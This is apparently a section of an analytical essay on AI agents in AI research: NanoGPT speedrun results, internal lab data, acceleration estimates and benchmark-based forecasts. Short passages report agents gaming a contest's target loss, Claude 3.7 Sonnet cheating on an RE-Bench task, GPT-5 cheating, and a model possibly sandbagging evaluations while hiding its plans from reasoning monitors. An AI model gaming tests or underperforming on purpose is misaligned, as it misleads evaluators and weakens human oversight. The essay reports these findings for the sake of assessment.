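The NanoGPT speedrun is the best example of a contrived task that produced something of real value. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a small language model on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text as fast as possible. They can change almost everything else about the training method. Like RE-Bench, the contest has a fixed goal, fixed hardware and an automatic score.

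In 2024 one of the first records introduced a new optimiser called Muon. An optimiser is the rule that decides how to change a model's weights after each batch of training text. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together. If the proposed change to the matrix is

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the change in each, then Muon applies approximately UVᵀ. It keeps the directions but makes them all equally strong, so that a few dominant ones don't drown out the rest.

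Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. Muon gets close by repeating a step that needs only multiplication and addition, which GPUs do very quickly. In its simplest form the step is

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

and it turns a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. The method is a relative of the trick that finds 1/4 without dividing, described above for the RE-Bench task that bans division. Knowing how to replace an expensive operation with a cheap repeated one can evidently be useful outside a test.

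Muon made training in the speedrun 35 per cent faster than AdamW, according to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine learning library. That result alone didn't show that Muon would work for large models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* describes two changes that made it work for them: weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, and an adjustment to the size of the updates for different parts of the model. With these changes, Muon needed about half as much computing power as AdamW for the same result. The researchers used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 5.7 trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

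The Chinese company Moonshot AI then used a variant of Muon for its large model Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 6,000 times as many as the speedrun's original model, which had 124 million. NVIDIA now supports Muon in its software for large training runs and reports very little loss of speed.

This is strong evidence that work on a small, artificial problem can improve real AI development. It is weaker evidence that an agent's score on such a problem predicts its usefulness, because people invented Muon and other people worked out how to scale it up. A high score in the contest could also come from tricks that help only small models.

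### What people and agents contributed

METR (2026) classified all 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Together they had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR sorted the ideas by origin, and the contributions multiply to give the total:

| Origin of the idea | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
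| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6 times |

Most of the progress therefore came from applying known methods well. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newly released library, contributed about a 21-fold speedup. Invention became more common once the easily borrowed methods had run out. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

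Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 each credit an AI agent and a human. All four were real improvements, but METR rated them shallow to moderate, and none was an invention. One of the agents, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had overlooked for months.

The sample is too small to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, four records chosen at random would include no inventions about 20 per cent of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.2. The records also leave out failed attempts, the computing power the agents used, and how much their human partners directed them.

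In July 2026 METR (2026) ran its own test, which avoids some of these problems. It started six agents from a record set in March and let each spend up to $10,000 on model use and GPU time over five days. For comparison, METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that a 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 in wages. At that rate, $10,000 in wages would buy a 4 per cent improvement.

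Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The apparent gains came from random variation in training times.

METR summarises such results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones. The estimate was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but it depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If each 1 per cent improvement by people cost only $1,000, the horizons would be $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5, reversing their order.

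The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed the two agents' work and judged about 70 per cent of their ideas good enough to merge, but these accounted for only 60 per cent of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent of that from GPT-5.5. That is close to what METR found for SWE-bench Verified, although here one person judged ten changes. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster data loading and rejected changes that worked only because they matched the contest's exact target loss. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", which would be less useful for other models.

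Agents do better on a narrower version of the contest, in which they may change little besides the optimiser and its settings and must reach the target in as few training steps as possible. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks that spring. Their best run reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

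In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the agents started from 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent of that gap and Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent, so METR's July figures probably understate what newer models can do. The step counts don't show whether the agents' changes would also help a model thousands of times larger, as Muon did.

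## Evidence from inside AI laboratories

Open-source projects can show whether agents help with programming, but only the companies that build leading AI models can show whether agents speed up that work. Some internal figures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in the autumn of 2026 show agents failing at many tasks that benchmarks suggest they can do. There are also signs that research at OpenAI and Anthropic has sped up a good deal.

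### Agent use at OpenAI

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, OpenAI reported, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the company's list prices. In October the median was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These amounts don't measure how much work the agents got done, because they also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

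Agents' total running time stayed below the staff's total working time until June. By mid-August, it had reached the 3.1 agent workdays per human workday mentioned at the start. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours an agent spends on a failed task add as much to the total as eight hours on a successful one.

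Two other observations are closer to results. In August, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran more per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often. Posts in one of the main internal support channels fell, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because so few people came. OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that took over the questions, so agents have probably removed a real obstacle in troubleshooting.

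### Success on delegated tasks

In November OpenAI estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Very few contrived tasks cover either activity, so benchmark scores would not have shown this difference.

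The success rates depend on several judgements by AI. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 57 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. The November figures come from an updated method, so they can't simply be added to the September ones.

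Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. Suppose that in March they give agents 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and the agents succeed at 40 per cent of the easy tasks and 10 per cent of the hard ones, or 34 per cent overall. By October the agents' success rate is 20 percentage points higher on both kinds, but researchers now give them 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones. Overall success is then 42 per cent, a rise of only eight points. The overall rate can also overstate improvement. If researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate only those, it rises even though the agents are no better.

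OpenAI's researchers have increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks, which suggests the published figures understate the improvement. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human removes part of this bias, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

Agents can also be useful without succeeding unaided. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. OpenAI counts this as evidence that agents still need a lot of steering, but it is equally a reason not to treat every task outside the 35 per cent as wasted effort.

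### How much research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If the rater overcounted joint efforts as led by Claude, the estimate would be too high for every month. The increase is therefore more trustworthy than the level, provided that Anthropic used the same rater throughout. But Claude's share can rise without Claude taking over anything that people used to do. If staff still lead 100 projects and Claude leads 35 that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude's share is 35/135, or 26 per cent.

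Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nears full automation by year-end. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1 per cent in February through 26 per cent in August reaches 50 per cent in February 2027. If the odds had instead kept multiplying at the same rate, Claude would have passed 50 per cent in October 2026.

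### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the new figures to test forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He compared the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks imply. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results.

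| Source of the 80 per cent horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Capabilities index, for the leading model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The first and third rows convert a model's score on the capabilities index into the horizon it would probably have on METR's tasks. For the leading model on 1 September, that horizon is 26.7 hours. Dividing this by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The multiples of 33 and 41 correspond to benchmark horizons of six to seven hours for the matching models.

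OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula, described above, assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a constant β each time task length doubles. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the two bands, the published rates give the following:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

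The 16-minute figure is close to Naam's for OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't depend on an unusual method. The table also shows, as Naam observed, that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon has grown slowly. But the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which fits METR's trend fairly well. It grew faster than the 80 per cent horizon because agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

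The 80 per cent horizon is also much more sensitive to small errors. If October's success rate for the longer band were 33 per cent instead of 35, the estimated 80 per cent horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50 per cent horizon would hardly change. Naam's multiples therefore use the part of the curve that these data determine least well. The gap between the benchmark horizon and OpenAI's is smaller at 50 per cent success. METR's 80 per cent horizons are typically a fifth of its 50 per cent ones, so a benchmark horizon of six and a half hours at 80 per cent corresponds to about 33 hours at 50 per cent, or 15 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

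### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that the capabilities index may not be the right measure. Horizons derived from it extend well beyond 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its own estimates unreliable, so the conversion could be badly wrong for the newest models. But a different index would have to lower the horizons more than thirtyfold to remove the gap, and the *AI 2027* figures, which don't depend on the index, are even further from the internal ones.

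Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. This matters most for the third row of the table, which compares OpenAI's and Google's internal results with the best model from any company. The first row avoids the problem by matching the models. Naam uses little Anthropic data, explaining that Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The comparison therefore can't show how well agents perform at Anthropic.

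The most serious of the three objections is that some tasks may be impossible. Researchers may ask for a bug fix when the bug is in somebody else's software, or for an improvement that doesn't exist. People have completed most of the tasks in METR's suite, so few of those can be impossible. If 15 per cent of delegated tasks at OpenAI were impossible, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 54 and 41 per cent, and their 80 per cent horizon would be 34 minutes, about twice as long. If more than one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed less than 80 per cent of the time. This objection could plausibly halve Naam's multiple, but it can't explain a factor of 33 unless impossible tasks are very common.

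A difference in whose time the two measures count may matter more. METR times people who are new to a project, and in the comparison Witkin cites, contractors took five to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a benchmark horizon of six and a half hours corresponds to 22 to 78 minutes of that researcher's time. This difference would then explain most of the gap, and the remaining factor of two to seven could come from impossible tasks, vague requests and the general messiness of real work.

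Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence that a benchmark horizon should not be read as hours of laboratory work, and METR also rejects that reading. They are weaker evidence that agents are improving slowly. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, but at a 50 per cent success rate, horizons in the internal data grow at roughly the rate that METR measured on its own tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

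A company could benefit greatly from agents that fail at many of their tasks, so the speed at which its models are improving also matters. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis.

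Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented", but it had limits. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove non-public information, and told METR that the redactions mentioned at the start were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers shouldn't assume that the full version would settle the matter.

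The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate falls to 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case the Anthropic-only figure is better. METR judges overall that the rate of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This judgement applies to clearly specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026)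 summarises the finding without that qualification, describing Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and thinks other factors probably influenced the first part, in late 2025. Its reasons for attributing most of the rest to AI are redacted. In METR's favour, its team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

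### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

With so few models, several different curves fit the index scores. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and the same rate of progress before and after it. That explanation is hard to maintain when the unreleased models are included, because their scores continue along a steeper line.

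dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to learn to use it. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled. Hiring may also have contributed, since two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it as one of the biggest factors.

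In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist raises a more fundamental challenge. The rate of progress on the public capabilities index about doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The rate of progress of Anthropic's models didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credits the 2024 acceleration to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time, so nostalgebraist asks why the later one needs a different explanation. Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

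This explanation accounts for the size and shape of both changes. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, because a better training method can raise scores without faster growth in compute. The explanation also fits METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration in 2025. METR and nostalgebraist mainly disagree about why progress has stayed fast in 2026, and the evidence that persuaded METR on this point isn't public.

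Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's November data should reduce confidence in METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so similar agents should have produced a similar acceleration at OpenAI. Researchers' use of agents there has grown by about 900 per cent since July, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. The comparison is useful, but this levelling-off has more than one possible explanation. Experiments need computing power, which agents can't supply, and researchers may be running larger or better-chosen experiments.

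### Measuring progress with benchmarks

METR's estimate can't settle whether benchmarks predict research progress, because it measures progress with an index made of benchmarks. Each benchmark correlates with the index partly because the index includes it, but this effect is small. If an index is the average of n unrelated tests with equal spread, each test has a correlation of 1/√n with it, which is only 0.16 for an index of 37 benchmarks.

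A larger problem is that the same training can raise every benchmark at once. dprkay estimates that Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that it previously rose by about 15. If seven of the additional 14 points came from training models more heavily on automatically scored tasks, progress in the underlying ability would have sped up by a factor of 22/15, or about 1.5, instead of 1.9. dprkay also points out that benchmark designers react to new models and developers react to new benchmarks, which may push index scores towards a straight line regardless of how ability changes.

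AI assistance could strengthen this effect. Agents are most useful for improving what a program can score, so a laboratory that uses many of them may improve its benchmark results faster than anything else. METR's estimate would then be correct for the well-specified tasks METR says it describes, but too high for research that requires judgement.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A measure that doesn't depend on task benchmarks has been available since 22 November 2026. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a new text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its loss on that text is

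L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower is better for both.

OpenAI published its record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), using its own code as the unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees perplexity as a possible basis for coordinating a slowdown in AI development.

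Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss depends on computing power, would suggest a slowdown instead. If each tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the remaining avoidable loss, the first increase lowers it by 0.10, from 1.00 to 0.90, and the second by 0.09, to 0.81. A company that increases its computing power at a steady rate should therefore see shrinking gains. OpenAI must have changed something else, such as its training methods, its data or the rate at which it adds computing power.

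Pretraining loss has clear advantages as a criterion for research benchmarks. It has no time limit or artificial rules, and a model can't lower it by exploiting a scoring program. Private code is also unlikely to be in the training data by accident. However, OpenAI has to keep the sample fixed, because agents now write much of the company's code and a model would probably find text by similar models easier to predict.

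But the loss is a flawed measure of AI progress because it leaves out everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning models. It also doesn't show who or what caused an improvement. A fall seven times as fast doesn't mean that OpenAI's researchers are seven times as productive, since one much larger training run or one good idea could have the same effect. And because this is a single series from one company, anything else that rose sharply in 2026, including every research benchmark, would correlate with it.

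The record weakens Grendel1209's argument, because it suggests that OpenAI's progress has also sped up, at least in pretraining. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's pretraining loss are very different measurements from different companies, so their agreement is better evidence of a real acceleration than either would be alone.

### Low success rates and faster research

OpenAI's pretraining sped up in the same year that its agents, working alone, failed at more than half of all tasks longer than two hours. This is possible because delegation can save time even when agents usually fail. If a task would take a researcher six hours, and instructing an agent and checking its result takes 45 minutes, delegating saves time on average as long as the agent succeeds more than 12.5 per cent of the time. For a 12-minute task with five minutes of instruction and checking, the threshold is 42 per cent. Researchers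 therefore have good reason to delegate long tasks at which agents often fail, and the 80 per cent horizon is a poor guide to when an agent becomes worth using. This does not apply to work in which mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to notice.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the time saved. If agents complete 35 per cent of six-hour tasks and researchers redo the rest by hand, the average task takes 4.65 hours of human time, including the 45 minutes, so work goes 1.3 times as fast. If agents can complete another 35 per cent with half an hour of human help per task, the average falls to 2.7 hours and work goes 2.2 times as fast. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that progress grows with researcher speed to the power 0.55, which implies that models would improve between 1.15 and 1.5 times as fast.

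OpenAI's survey of its researchers suggests a gain of similar size. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If 60 per cent of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply the value of the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, but researchers probably exaggerate less when forced to choose between agents and colleagues than when estimating their own speed-up directly.

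Doubling the overall pace of progress would take much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more in three steps:

- Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If compute growth stays the same, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
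- Finding better methods requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra takes as support. Such self-reports have been unreliable, as METR's trial with open-source developers showed, and a factor of 10 is far above the 1.3 to 2.2 that OpenAI's success rates suggest. Anthropic's agents may be much better than OpenAI's, or its researchers may use them better. Otherwise, either Anthropic's progress has sped up by less than a factor of two, or something besides saved labour explains most of the increase.

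The same question applies to OpenAI's data. If agents have roughly doubled its researchers' speed, that alone can't explain a sevenfold change in how fast the loss falls. Most of the change would have to come from computing power, data or a few unusually good ideas. Agents might have contributed to those ideas, but a calculation of hours saved wouldn't count that contribution. OpenAI could check whether they did by listing the changes that lowered the loss in 2026 and recording, for each one, who or what proposed it, how many alternatives agents tested first, and whether the researchers would have found it that year anyway.

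## What a score can justify in forecasts and safety decisions

Forecasters and safety staff have to judge whether research automation is near before a laboratory's records can show whether agents sped up its research. Benchmark scores are often a large part of their evidence. They may conclude that automation isn't near if a model fails a benchmark (ruling out), or that it is near if the model succeeds (ruling in). A benchmark can be good for ruling out but almost useless for ruling in.

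### Ruling out and ruling in

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that automation is near. If it is, models will saturate a certain benchmark with a probability of 95 per cent. If it isn't, they will still do so with a probability of 60 per cent, because a model can get very good at short tasks without being able to run a research project. By Bayes' rule, the probability that automation is near after success is

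0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.28

and after failure it is

0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 0.03

Success raises the forecaster's estimate that the model is close to automating research from 20 to 28 per cent, while failure lowers it to 3 per cent. Failure is stronger evidence than success because a model close to automating research would almost certainly pass, but so would many other models.

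Other invented figures show how much the result depends on the test:

| Test | Chance of success if automation is near | Chance of success if it isn't | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| A much easier benchmark | 99% | 90% | 22% | 2% |
| The example above, with poor prompts and tools | 70% | 45% | 28% | 12% |
| Month-long open-ended projects | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |

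To conclude that automation is near, a forecaster needs a test that models would rarely pass otherwise. People with the same evidence often disagree about how rarely models would pass. Toner and colleagues describe some observers who see AI's growing role in laboratories as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The sceptics would expect AI to spread through laboratories whether or not full automation was near, so its spread doesn't change their minds.

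Success on several benchmarks doesn't necessarily make a strong case either, because scores on different benchmarks usually rise together. If the forecaster had two such benchmarks and treated them as independent, success on both would raise the estimate to 39 per cent. The right figure is closer to 28 per cent, because the first success already made the second likely.

Programming may already show the limits of using a high score to conclude that a model can do real work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, models would have a 50 per cent time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90 per cent horizon more like hours or days. Such a model would saturate most automatically scored coding benchmarks, but a laboratory still couldn't rely on it for a month of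 unsupervised work.

### Three objections to ruling out

A model may fail because the evaluator gave it poor prompts or tools. With this possibility included, the table shows a 12 per cent chance that automation is near even if the model fails, four times the chance in the original example. Outside evaluators are especially likely to underestimate a model because they have little time with it. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, while a company's own staff can spend months learning how to get the best results from a model.

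A model could also underperform on purpose, for instance to avoid restrictions that a high score would trigger. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system read the model's written reasoning for signs of this. According to METR, the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model gave METR more confidence in the results. However, reviewing the written reasoning would not catch a model that could plan to fail without writing the plan down.

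The most important objection for policy is that AI can greatly speed up research before fully automating it. If agents did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction, a test for full automation would correctly be negative, but progress could still be much faster than before. A failed test is therefore evidence only about the level of automation it tests for.

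### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

The best-known forecast based on a research benchmark is Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI that can do the coding involved in AI research, but not necessarily choose the experiments. The AI must code 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 copies for every research engineer it has.

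One of their two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with the date when models saturate RE-Bench and adds time for everything that RE-Bench leaves out. The added time makes it explicit that a high score alone is weak evidence that models can automate real research.

Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. They dropped the task of predicting settings from small runs because agents could succeed by luck. They also dropped the task that bans division, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They set saturation at a normalised score of 1.5, roughly what the best person would achieve on each task. The best agent at the time scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reaches 1.5 in 2026.

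They then listed the gaps between such an agent and a superhuman coder. The estimates below are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Software projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
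| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of up to 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as fast, in 30 times the numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
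| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland's largest estimate comes from METR's data. An agent that saturates RE-Bench should have an 80 per cent time horizon of about two and a half hours. Reaching a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, takes six more doublings. At three months per doubling, the middle of the range Lifland and Jurkovic considered, that takes 18 months.

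The estimate for feedback loops has much less support. RE-Bench lets an agent check its score at any time, so Lifland guessed how much worse agents would do without that help and multiplied this by two further guesses, which gave a range of 0.8 to 45 months. FutureSearch's forecasters had good reason to expect a larger gap, because agents in RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts only 3.4 times. Agents that depend so heavily on instant scores will probably lose more performance without them than people will.

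The simulation shortens the total because AI should speed up its own development. It also allows for companies having better models than the public has. In April 2025, Lifland's median date from this method was December 2028, Jurkovic's was in 2027 and FutureSearch's was in 2032.

### Criticisms and revisions

Critics made several objections to the method:

- People are bad at listing what a job requires, so forecasters tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones.
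- The S-shaped curve needs a maximum score for RE-Bench, which nobody knows.
- The predicted date of saturation didn't fit the same forecasters' predictions about time horizons.

The row for other gaps partly addresses the objection about missing gaps, but its value is a guess. The maximum score matters less, since changing it by 0.25 moves the saturation date by only about half a year. The inconsistency with time horizons is more damaging, and the forecasters conceded that perhaps RE-Bench shouldn't be in the model.

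A rough calculation shows that RE-Bench contributes little to the forecast dates. Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all its RE-Bench runs in February 2026, though by a different measure from the one in the forecast. If that counts as saturation, adding each forecaster's median estimates for the remaining gaps, at the 2024 pace, gives late 2028 for Jurkovic, 2029 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. These dates span more than three years, and all of the difference comes from the forecasters' judgements about gaps that RE-Bench doesn't measure.

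Forecasters also have to estimate how much AI will speed up progress. Lifland and Jurkovic expected methods to improve 5 to 60 per cent faster at saturation than in 2024. They attributed half of all progress to methods, so overall progress would be 2.5 to 30 per cent faster. METR estimates a far larger gain at Anthropic, where progress has roughly doubled in speed. If progress had been twice as fast since February 2026, Lifland's 42.5 months would shrink to about 21 and end in late 2027.

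Lifland's May 2025 revision of the model moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added eight months. The forecasts have since moved earlier. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that group member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. The group's mid-2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier still.

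These dates aren't directly comparable with the original ones because they refer to an "automated coder". AI Futures defines this as an AI valuable enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new definition depends on AI's value to a company, not on a list of abilities. The group first used METR's coding time horizons to predict when such an AI would arrive, and has since added methods based on uplift and revenue. This change is sensible because uplift and revenue are closer than a test score to the outcome being forecast.

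### METR's pilot study of forecasters

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten "superforecasters" how much different test results would change their expectations. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience in forecasting AI, and the superforecasters had excellent records of predicting general events.

The participants estimated the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much computing power to get the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Participants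 then estimated the probability again, assuming that AI had reached various milestones by 2027.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups agreed that they would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027. One participant also expected developers to train for the test, even if unintentionally. Another pointed out that RE-Bench doesn't seem to capture novelty and open-ended planning.

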